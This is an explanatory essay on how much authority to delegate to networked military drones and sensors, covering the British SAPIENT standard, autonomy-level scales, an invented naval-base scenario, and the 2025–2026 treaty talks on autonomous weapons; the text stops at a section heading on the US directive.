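# Human Supervision of Networked Uncrewed Vehicles and Sensors: How Much to Delegate and How to Control It

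## What these networks are and what people delegate to them

In human supervision of networked uncrewed vehicles and sensors, one person or a small team oversees many machines that share data and divide work among themselves. The machines include vehicles with nobody aboard that travel in the air, on land, or on or under water, and sensors such as cameras, radars and laser scanners. Armed forces and security services use them to guard bases and borders, stop hostile drones and find targets. The supervisor sets the network's goals, watches what it does and can step in, but does not steer each machine by hand.

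This depends on delegation, which means giving a machine the authority to carry out a function without asking a person each time. Most delegated functions are routine, such as turning a camera towards a movement or dropping a radar contact that looks like a gull. A few are far from routine, because some networks can also jam, ram or shoot.

One reason to delegate is that within 20 to 30 minutes of continuous work, people watching screens notice suspicious events more slowly or miss them. Thomas, Marshall and colleagues, in *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)*, gave this decline as a motive for building the British system described below. A second reason is staffing. When Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in uncrewed systems for *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, two or three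 people typically ran one vehicle, and the US Department of Defense wanted a single supervisor to run several, with software making up for the smaller crew. A third reason is speed. The UK plans a "targeting web" that will connect sensors, "deciders" and effectors, an effector being anything that acts on a target, from a jammer to a missile. In the prototype described in *Building the Digital Targeting Web*, by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the "decider" is a group of people working with numerous AI agents.

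### From detection to action

Since 2013, Dstl has also worked with industry to develop SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology), the clearest example of how the work is divided. SAPIENT is an architecture and a message standard that lets buyers combine sensors and software from different makers. Its two main kinds of module are sensor modules, which collect and interpret their own data, and a central module, which combines their reports and assigns them tasks. The current standard calls the central module a fusion node. Both kinds are component agents, meaning parts of the network that can make some decisions themselves.

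Processing begins inside the sensor. A thermal camera built by Durham University, for example, detects a warm shape, estimates its position on the ground, tracks it, and scores what it is doing (loitering, crawling, walking, running, throwing, climbing). It then sends a short message with the position, the classification and a confidence figure. It sends imagery only when the central module requests a snapshot. Sensors also adjust themselves. A radar steers its beam within its field of view and changes its power to get a better return. Thomas and colleagues call a machine "autonomous" when it optimises some quantity to determine its action, as these sensors do, and "automatic" when it follows a fixed script.

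The network then merges the sensors' reports. If a man crawls towards a fence in view of a thermal camera, a radar and a laser scanner, the supervisor sees three intruders unless something matches up the three reports. The central module links them into one track, a running record of a single object's position, type and behaviour. It weights each sensor by a model of how well that sensor has actually been performing. Because the module can check reports against each other, sensors can report at lower confidence. Designers of other systems usually make a sensor wait for 50 per cent confidence before it reports, whereas some SAPIENT sensors start at 20 per cent. The central module normally works without the raw data, which Thomas and colleagues concede is sub-optimal for fusion. They accept this because it saves bandwidth and lets buyers swap sensors freely.

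To distinguish threats from other tracks, the system needs the supervisor to define which zones matter and which kinds of object count in each. This is the supervisor's main contribution at this stage, often made once, at installation. The central module then ranks events against those priorities and raises an alert when its confidence is high enough.

Assigning machines to tasks is the delegated work that most resembles management. The central module compares a very large number of possible assignments by how much each would improve the available information about the threats the supervisor cares about. Thomas and colleagues describe two steerable cameras that must cover a secure area and, at lower priority, a power cabinet. When something appears by the cabinet, both cameras turn to it. The chance that somebody has entered the secure area unseen then grows over time, so the module occasionally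 turns one camera back to check. The optimisation produces this sequence without anyone scripting it. A supervisor who saw a camera turn away from an intruder could easily mistake this for a fault.

The orders leave some decisions to the module that receives them. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023), a specification that a British standard has since replaced, lists examples such as looking for one type of threat in one region, or confirming what another sensor has seen. The receiving module works out the angle and zoom. It can reject a task and give a reason. It can also ask permission to change mode, for instance to make a slow three-dimensional scan, and may be refused and given a time after which to try again. The permission normally comes from the central module, which is software, so a sensor may wait for approval each time without a person being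 involved.

The first sensors were fixed in place, but since March 2024 the standard has also covered sensors and effectors on moving platforms, and networks arranged in a hierarchy. A drone ordered to inspect a place must plan a route and fly it, so navigation and collision avoidance are delegated too. The specification has included effectors since 2021. Marshall and colleagues expect the central module to generate most tasks on its own, but they let an operator overrule it where a human in the loop "may be necessary", and give effectors as their example. The specification allows for a human decision about force but leaves it to others to require one.

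The public evidence for how well these networks perform is weaker than the publicity suggests. At a demonstration in 2015, 13 sensors guarded a fenced compound. In the last scenario, intruders came from two sides at once and disabled a radar, a laser scanner and a thermal camera, leaving one side of the fence unwatched. The three sensors had reported the tampering, and the central module turned a camera and another radar to cover the gap. The government's summary, *Plug and play autonomous sensors*, stresses that this happened without human control, and an enthusiastic retelling, sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026), calls the system "comprehensively validated". Thomas and colleagues, who ran the demonstration, claimed much less. They called it a qualitative assessment and noted that real sites would be unlikely to have so many overlapping sensors. The demonstration established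 that the chain can run end to end, but they gathered no performance figures, such as rates of missed intruders or false alarms.

Adoption has outpaced that evidence. According to Dstl's guidance, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, SAPIENT is now the Ministry of Defence's standard for counter-drone systems, NATO is adopting it as the basis of a recommendation to its members, and SAPIENT equipment helped protect the alliance's 2025 summit in The Hague. sUAS News reports that in one NATO exercise, 31 sensor modules from different makers connected to 13 decision-making modules. This is good evidence that the modules can exchange messages, but it doesn't show that the judgements in those messages are right. The same guidance acknowledges that AI running on the sensors can produce "false alarms, inconsistencies and errors", and gives this as the reason for combining several sensors.

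Delegation matters before the end of this chain, where something gets hit, and the earlier steps deserve more suspicion than they get. In the demonstration, the laser scanners classified some returns as noise and suppressed them at source, so neither the central module nor the operator saw them. The central module can also order a sensor to change its detection threshold when false alarms increase. It is sensible to automate these steps, since the alternative is an exhausted guard watching a wall of screens. But each one affects what the supervisor can know, and the supervisor isn't consulted at the time.

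### Levels and loops

Engineers have long described delegation by levels of autonomy, steps on a scale that record how much of a function the machine does and what remains for the person. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their original table ran to three pages. In the condensed form that most people now use, the ten levels are roughly these:

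1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if the computer's own rules call for it.
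10. It chooses and acts alone, and ignores the person.

The veto window is the time a supervisor has at level 6 to stop an action the machine has announced. Sheridan and Verplank wanted a vocabulary for the ways a person and a computer might share a job. They were not predicting a progression to level 10, and they thought fully autonomous undersea robots were out of reach at the time.

A single number is a poor description of a system that does several things at once, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A SAPIENT camera that finds and classifies people by itself is highly automated on the first two functions. If it then only recommends a response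 to a guard, it is at about level 4 on the third. Cook and Smallman extended the model so that 13 specialists from a maker of uncrewed aircraft could record which tasks software already did and which it should do in future.

Soldiers and diplomats more often talk about loops. The loop is the cycle in which a machine senses, computes and acts. *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling, 2015), a review for the Australian defence department, defines three arrangements in its glossary. A human in the loop approves significant actions before they happen. A human on the loop doesn't have to approve actions but can countermand a bad decision. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts without oversight. (The US directive on autonomy in weapons has its own legal categories, which only partly match these.) The first two arrangements differ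 most when the supervisor does nothing, because the action then goes ahead only if the human is on the loop. On the ten-level scale, the boundary between them falls between levels 5 and 6.

The phrases are less precise than they sound. Pilling defines "supervised autonomy" as a system whose human is *outside* the loop and monitors it in order to override it, which is nearly what the same glossary calls "on the loop" a page earlier. At level 7, a person may count as on the loop yet learn of each action only once it is over. That person can stop a patrol that is still under way, but not a shot. A network also has many loops, so a supervisor can be in one, such as the decision to launch an interceptor, and out of dozens of others that feed it.

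In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, told the department to stop using levels. Its main complaint was that the military services had treated descriptive terms as a development plan, in which vehicles would move up a level as the technology improved. Money and attention then went to the computer, when what mattered was how well the computer and its operator performed together. The panel blamed this for brittle designs that needed extra staff to cover the gaps. It also objected that a level seems to describe a whole vehicle for a whole mission, whereas some functions may need a person's approval while others run alone, and the mix changes between take-off, search and landing. Sheridan had been uneasy too, remarking in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

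In place of levels, the panel proposed that designers consider who is using the system, since a vehicle operator and a mission commander need different help, follow the system through the phases of a mission, and set out the trade-offs each piece of automation creates elsewhere in the system. This is good advice for someone buying or building a system. It is less useful for arguing about how much to delegate, because it describes the system without giving a position on that question. The panel's objections also apply much more strongly to a label for a whole vehicle than to a label for one function in one phase. Parasuraman and colleagues had already proposed labelling functions separately, though not phases, twelve years earlier.

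Another way to fix the ten-level scale is to add a second axis. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, describes a scheme by Bradshaw and colleagues that separates self-sufficiency (what a machine can do without help) from self-directedness (what its users leave it free to do). The ten levels combine the two, so a sensor that is nearly always right and one that is right half the time can both operate at level 7. Using two axes makes it easier to see when users are likely to over-trust a machine that has much freedom but little ability, or underuse a capable one that has little freedom. When both are high, the machine relieves its operators of most of the work, but Krause points out that an error in combat could then be disastrous because so little human oversight remains.

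Royal Navy speakers at an undersea defence conference in April 2024 also proposed two axes, though different ones. They urged the audience to drop linear scales and assess human involvement and human control separately, according to UDT's *The Navy's insights into seamless integration of maritime unmanned systems* (2024). The distinction is presumably meant to catch cases such as an operator who is heavily involved, watching every second of a mission, but has no control because they cannot change its course.

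Neither scheme fully covers a network, because both describe how one machine and the people responsible for it divide the work. In a network, the machines also send each other commands, and how freely one can act depends on what the others send it. With nothing better available, the ten levels are adequate as long as each number applies to a single function at a single stage of a mission.

### An invented example: the naval base

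Later sections return to the following invented case. A naval base has 24 fixed sensors around its shore and harbour, 8 patrol drones, 4 uncrewed boats and a few interceptors, which are small aircraft that can bring down an intruding drone or disable a boat. One supervisor sits in the control room. The network is modelled on SAPIENT. Its sensors classify what they detect, and a central module merges their reports and assigns the vehicles. Before each shift the supervisor sets operating limits, which are the bounds of place, time, target type and behaviour that the machines must stay within.

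At two in the morning, a radar and a thermal camera detect something low on the water, heading for the harbour mouth. The central module merges the detections into one track, ranks it above the night's other contacts and sends a drone to look. The drone's camera shows a small boat with no lights. It could belong to a fisherman with a dead battery, or it could be an uncrewed boat full of explosives. While the supervisor studies the picture, a second alert arrives for a small drone over the fuel store.

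The table gives one plausible way to divide the work, using Sheridan and Verplank's levels.

| Function | What the network does | Level | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify | Sensors scan, identify objects and discard what they classify as noise | 8 | Can ask for the image behind a report |
| Merge reports into tracks | The central module matches reports and weighs the sensors | 8 | Can ask which sensors support a track |
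| Rank threats | The central module orders alerts by zone and type | 7 | Sets the priorities beforehand and sees the result |
| Point sensors and adjust thresholds | The central module issues tasks and the sensors choose their settings | 7 | Receives a notice of each change |
| Send a drone or boat to look | The central module picks the vehicle and announces the launch | 6 | Can veto within a set time |
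| Move | The vehicle plans its route and avoids collisions inside its limits | 7 | Can recall it |
| Warn an intruder by light or loudspeaker | The nearest vehicle prepares the warning | 5 | Approves |
| Launch an interceptor at an uncrewed drone | The central module proposes a target and an interceptor | 5 | Approves |
| Use force against a boat that may have people aboard | The central module recommends one course of action | 4 | Decides and gives the order |
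| Change the operating limits | Nothing | 1 | Does it alone |

No single level of autonomy describes this base, which was the Defense Science Board's point. The rows also depend on each other. When the supervisor approves an interceptor at level 5, the approval relies on a track that other functions assembled at level 8, from sensors whose thresholds the central module may have changed an hour earlier. The supervisor approves the launch but had no part in nearly everything that made it look right. Two alerts at once make matters worse, because the supervisor has to divide time between the boat and the drone.

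Most of the dispute about delegation concerns the lower rows of that table, and there are four competing views. Supporters of the first want states to adopt binding rules that keep people in control of force. Supporters of the second, which underlies US policy, trust commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment and have officials review new weapons before the forces receive them. Supporters of the third want each agent's freedom to match the trust it has earned, rising or falling during a mission, an arrangement known as variable autonomy. Supporters of the fourth want to delegate widely because radio links fail and attacks can happen too fast for people to respond. The four groups disagree about how many machines one person can really supervise, whether trust in individual agents justifies trust in the network, whether a supervisor can stop a wrong action in time, and who is accountable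 for the result.

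## The case for binding rules that keep people in control of force

Supporters of the first view want a treaty that limits what any armed force may delegate to machines that can kill or destroy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, has made the fullest legal case. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, and Human Rights Watch have argued for a treaty in public. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push among states in 2026. By September 2026, 130 states had expressed general support for a binding instrument, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots.

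Supporters of binding rules are concerned about autonomous weapon systems, which the ICRC's May 2021 position defines as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Once someone switches on such a weapon, it strikes whenever its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user doesn't choose the particular target and may not know what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. These weapons don't require AI. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, along with the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles.

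### Two versions of the rule

News reports often suggest a simple rule that a person must approve each attack. Swissinfo's account of the November 2026 talks, reposted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, described the goal as a ban on weapons that can kill "without a human giving the final order to fire". This would hold the use of force at level 5 or below on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so a supervisor who could only veto an attack would not be enough.

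A rule that a person must approve each use of force is easy to state, and after a bad strike investigators at least know to ask who gave the order. But it would outlaw some defences that navies already rely on, because a crew can't approve every burst of fire at an incoming missile. It also sets no standard for the approval itself, so an operator who approved every request without review would comply.

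The ICRC asks for something different. Its aim, in the words of ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". It would have states ban two kinds outright. One is the unpredictable weapon, whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other is the anti-personnel weapon, which a person's presence or a profile of a person sets off. States could keep the rest within limits:

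- on targets, which would have to be military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships;
- on how long the weapon operates, over what area, and how many times it may strike;
- on the situation, so that the weapon operates only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- on supervision, so that a person can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

Most of the proposed rules resemble the operating limits that a supervisor already sets before a shift. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026), they also resemble what armed forces mostly do now. Forces typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and ships, use most of them where there are no civilians, fix many in place, and have an operator watch almost all of them in real time. Mines are the exception, and the ICRC treats their history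 as a warning. If this is right, much of the proposed law would change little for armed forces today, but it would block their move towards mobile weapons, swarms and a wider range of targets.

The two versions differ less in practice than they seem to. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* welcomed the ICRC's position and presented the ICRC's two bans and its regulations as the key components of a future law. The coalition counted 98 states at the November conference that favoured negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, but these states could still disagree about its contents, including whether to adopt the stricter rule.

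The ICRC's limits give some unexpected results at the invented naval base. Read literally, the ban on anti-personnel weapons wouldn't protect a fisherman aboard the unlit boat heading for the harbour mouth, because the target profile describes a boat and not a person. The limit on targets would protect him, since a small unlit boat is not a military objective by nature. The drone over the fuel store is a harder case because a hobbyist and an attacker may fly the same commercial model, with the same shape and radar signature. Under the ICRC's rules, the interceptors could not launch themselves at that type of drone, even though nobody is aboard and the guards would want it gone. A person would have to look and decide, as the base's arrangement already requires.

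### Why the ICRC thinks limits follow from the law of war

The argument rests on three rules of international humanitarian law (the law of war). Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take steps to spare civilians. The ICRC reads all three as calling for human judgement about particular circumstances.

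With an ordinary weapon, the attacker makes that judgement about a known target at a known moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon must make it before activating the weapon. The user must therefore consider every strike the weapon might carry out, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and time it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes between activation and a strike. Nobody could do this for a weapon roaming a city for a week, but it is possible for one that fires only at missiles over open sea for an hour. The ICRC's limits are meant to reduce the possibilities to a number that a commander can think through.

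The difficulty is with targets whose legal status changes. A tank remains a military objective all day, but a civilian truck that an army borrows to move troops is one only while the army is using it. People can change status even faster, and a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one raising a rifle to fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC concludes that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

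The ICRC's most far-reaching claim about networks is that complex swarms using machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal. It argues that such swarms may show emergent behaviour, where the group does things nobody designed into any one member, so a user could only assign probabilities to what the swarm will do. That inference is too quick, because artillery crews also work with probabilities, and the law accepts their weapons when they can keep the spread of shells within bounds. Finding out whether a commander can keep a given swarm's behaviour within bounds requires testing that swarm in the conditions where it will operate. The ICRC's claim is much stronger against systems that keep learning after launch, because the system in use is no longer the one the commander tested.

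### Meaningful human control

In 2013, Article 36, a British disarmament group, began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, which gave campaigners a name for what was missing when nobody chose the target. The phrase caught on partly because it was vague. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people control what they do if the process that produces their action responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this theory into two conditions for machines, both of which they considered necessary.

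They call one condition tracking. The system, in which they include the people and institutions around the machine, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would hold fire because a child has walked into view, the system must hold fire too. They call the other condition tracing. For whatever the system does, at least one person involved in designing or using it must be able to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may justly hold them responsible.

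Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but the system may fail both conditions, because the operator's reasons make no difference to the outcome and the operator may not understand how the light works. A well-designed machine with nobody watching could in principle meet both. The account therefore gives little support to the stricter version of the treaty and fits the ICRC's better. The ICRC's limits can be read as making tracking achievable, because they confine a weapon to settings where the only facts that matter are the few it can sense. Its demand that users understand and predict the weapon's effects partly meets the tracing condition.

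A network makes both conditions harder to meet. At the base, one machine finds the target and another acts on it. Suppose the thermal camera classifies the boat as a probable attack craft, the central module merges this with a radar track, and an armed boat moves in. The supervisor would want to hold back if a man were waving from the deck. But the camera sends imagery only on request. If nobody requests it and the camera's routine message cannot report a man waving, the camera never passes on the one fact that should stop the attack. The camera and the armed boat have both worked to specification, but the network as a whole has failed to track the supervisor's reasons. Testing each machine separately would not reveal this failure. A designer would have to start with the reasons for holding fire and check that the network can carry each one from the sensor that might detect it to the machine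 that must stop.

Tracing also fails, because it requires at least one person who can understand the capabilities and effects of the whole system, and here each person understands only a part. The camera's makers know how it confuses boats with debris, the central module's programmers know how it weights reports, the installer chose the zones, and the supervisor knows the harbour. Standards that let buyers swap sensors freely make it harder to find someone who understands the whole, because nobody may have studied the combination in use on a given night. Without such a person, the base risks a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame.

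A weakness of the account is that it gives no measure of how much tracking is enough. Designers, commanders and the public may have conflicting reasons, and no machine responds to all of them, so two engineers could apply the conditions to the same network and disagree. The conditions are more useful for finding faults in a design than for certifying one, and a treaty would need a cruder rule, such as a list of permitted targets.

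### What the view leaves free

The ICRC's proposals would allow a drone to plan its own route. Its legal paper excludes navigation from the definition of an autonomous weapon, along with locking on to a target that a person has already chosen. Search and sensor tasking also fall outside the definition, as long as the machine doesn't go on to apply force. At the base, every step up to sending a drone to look could run without a human in the loop and still comply with both versions of the rule.

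The ICRC also sets aside "decision support systems", software that helps a person decide. At the base, the central module recommends a target and the supervisor approves it. Because a person has intervened, the network is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, and it satisfies both versions of the rule. But if the supervisor has ten seconds, two alerts and no picture, the target was really chosen when the camera labelled it "attack craft" in its message, and the approval was a formality. A treaty confined to weapons that act with no human intervention would not cover this arrangement, which is probably the most common one in networks of this kind.

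Diplomats have had the same difficulty in defining a lethal autonomous weapon. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the choice of defining functions, and in particular how to treat "identify", among the most debated issues of a week of talks in September 2025. That December's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined such a weapon as a combination of parts that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Including "identify" reflects the importance of classification, but it may also narrow the definition. A government could argue that a system falls outside the definition if a person confirms the identification, even if software does the rest.

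Other wording in the draft suits networks better. The definition covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, so a state could not easily escape the rules by putting the sensor on one vehicle and the gun on another. A system can also meet the definition even if a person set the target parameters beforehand.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States have led the opposition to a treaty, mainly arguing that the law of war already covers these weapons. Russia's delegate made this argument at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate accepted that the law applies in full and that human control matters, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of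 control. In this view, autonomous weapons could even reduce the harm war does to civilians.

The argument that existing law is enough is stronger than campaigners tend to admit, and the ICRC's reasoning supports it. If that law already treats weapons with unpredictable effects as indiscriminate and makes attacks on people by autonomous weapons nearly impossible to justify, a government may fairly ask what a treaty would add.

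One answer is that binding rules could bring agreement about what the law requires. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree on whether a weapon that strikes five times has made one attack or five, and on whether an attack begins when someone switches the weapon on or when it finds a target. If it begins at activation, the commander must weigh every possible strike beforehand, but if it begins when the weapon finds a target, the judgement might be due when no human is making one. Austria warned the same September meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". ThePrint reported that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks, relayed a related argument from other states. They had argued that the law places duties on states and individuals, not machines, and that new rules could close the resulting gaps in accountability.

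The ICRC's proposal also goes beyond existing law. No general rule now forbids using an autonomous weapon to attack people if its user can somehow meet the legal tests each time, and no rule limits such weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC wants both restrictions to be fixed rules, and it cites precedents. Indiscriminate attacks were already unlawful before the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but many states decided that general rules and precautions had not been enough. States also agreed to prohibit blinding lasers before the weapon had spread. WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports that the ICRC told the March 2026 session that the text should not only restate the law but also clarify it and add measures specific to these weapons.

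Fixed limits forbid some attacks that would have been lawful and might have spared lives. Neither side has much evidence on whether autonomy reduces civilian harm. The ICRC responds to claims that autonomous weapons will be more precise by pointing to the devastation in today's most technologically advanced wars, but that is weak evidence of how these weapons compare with the alternatives in the same battle. Its argument for shared rules is stronger, because other states and the people near a network have no assurance about how it will behave if its owner judges it lawful under a private interpretation of "attack".

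### The treaty talks to November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the experts could write rules without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a "rolling text" that In den Bosch kept revising.

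The December 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it. States should have a human assess the legal obligations within a responsible chain of command. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during use, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it disables itself. The last measure would have restricted the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

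This was much closer to the ICRC's version than to the stricter one, because it did not require a person to approve each attack. The measures were also worded with "should". For a network, the clause on mission parameters is the most interesting and the least clear. When the central module at the base changes a sensor's detection threshold, it changes which objects can become targets, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that threshold is a mission parameter.

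By July 2026 the chair's draft had dropped the limit on targets, an omission the ICRC complained about in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft also lacked a ban on anti-personnel weapons. The ICRC still considered it strong enough to open negotiations, and urged states to keep its detailed measures on human control and its requirements for predictability and reliability. On 25 August the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans (quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

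On 4 September, the experts' last day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported doubts that they would agree on anything. They did adopt a report by consensus that day, after heavy cuts. The Washington Post later reconstructed how this happened from documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, and *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, summarised its findings. In a meeting closed to UN cameras and campaigners, US and Russian diplomats had the group delete requirements that the systems work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that humans review AI-identified targets before a strike. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) puts the deletion of human review first. The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations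 could not keep up with the changes. Austria's public statement supports the outline of this account. In it, Austria regretted that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, though it named no country.

The loss of the review provision matters particularly for networks, because the provision covered cases where a machine's classification amounts to the choice of target. The chair said the adopted text still required human judgement and control, with some detail on how to exercise it, and called the outcome "a monumental result". Human Rights Watch was less enthusiastic in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but still judged the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

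The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November, had to decide whether to begin negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the fullest account, though its writer openly supports a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, objectors had put all the proposal's operative parts in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

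The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting ends. JURIST reports that the United States, which regulates its own forces through a Pentagon directive, preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, and that Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was adequate. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator.

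This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now draft an instrument and not just elements of one. It is still a defeat for most states, which wanted more, and the veto that produced it will apply to every line of the new text. The count of 130 supporters also overstates how close states were to agreement. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most at the March 2026 session, 13 favoured a binding instrument, 8 did not support one and 5 had not declared a position.

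Løvold thinks states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could have stronger rules, but it would probably not bind the countries with the largest networks.

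## The case for commanders' judgment under official review

Supporters of the second view doubt that one rule on the human role could suit every mission. A ship's anti-missile guns may have to fire by themselves, while guarding a crowded harbour requires somebody to look first. They would leave the choice to commanders and rely on official review of new weapons. The United States has followed this approach since 2012. Its current rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023).

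The central standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government left "appropriate" open on purpose. In a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it explained that there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of one weapon.

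This approach divides the work according to what each group can know. Testers can find out in advance how often a seeker mistakes a fishing boat for an attack craft, or how it behaves under jamming, but they can't know which boats will be in the harbour on a given night or how much warning the guards will have. The commander may know those last two things but can't run a test programme. Under a treaty with fixed limits, diplomats would settle everything years ahead, and the limits could easily be too strict for the open sea or too loose for a city.

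The US government argued in a March 2018 white paper that automated identification, tracking and engagement can spare civilians by helping weapons hit military objectives more accurately. This possible benefit supports the US approach only if reviewers can tell which weapons achieve it and which don't. Officials also cite competition, saying that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its rivals do so first.

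### No human in the loop

US policy neither requires a human in the loop nor bans weapons that choose their own targets, although news reports often state otherwise. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment" means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander could meet the standard by establishing that a stretch of sea is empty of civilian shipping and then releasing a weapon to hunt warships there for an hour, even though nobody approves the individual strikes.

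Specialists sometimes read too much into the text as well. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal commentary from July 2026, takes the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. But the directive only requires officials to approve such a weapon first. It does not show whether they have approved one, and senior officials have not publicly confirmed that the United States has developed or is developing any.

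### Three categories of weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has malfunctioned.

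These categories correspond only roughly to a human in, out of and on the loop, though people commonly match them that way. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets on its own and choose the moment to fire, as long as a person picked the target. Many "fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous in this sense. A supervised weapon is still an autonomous one, so adding a supervisor doesn't by itself exempt a weapon from the stricter rules.

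A particular flotilla of enemy ships counts as a "specific target group", but a class of ship does not. A weapon that strikes whatever matches a general target profile is therefore autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, as it is under the ICRC's.

The directive leaves out some machines altogether, including unarmed platforms, mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

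### What the directive demands

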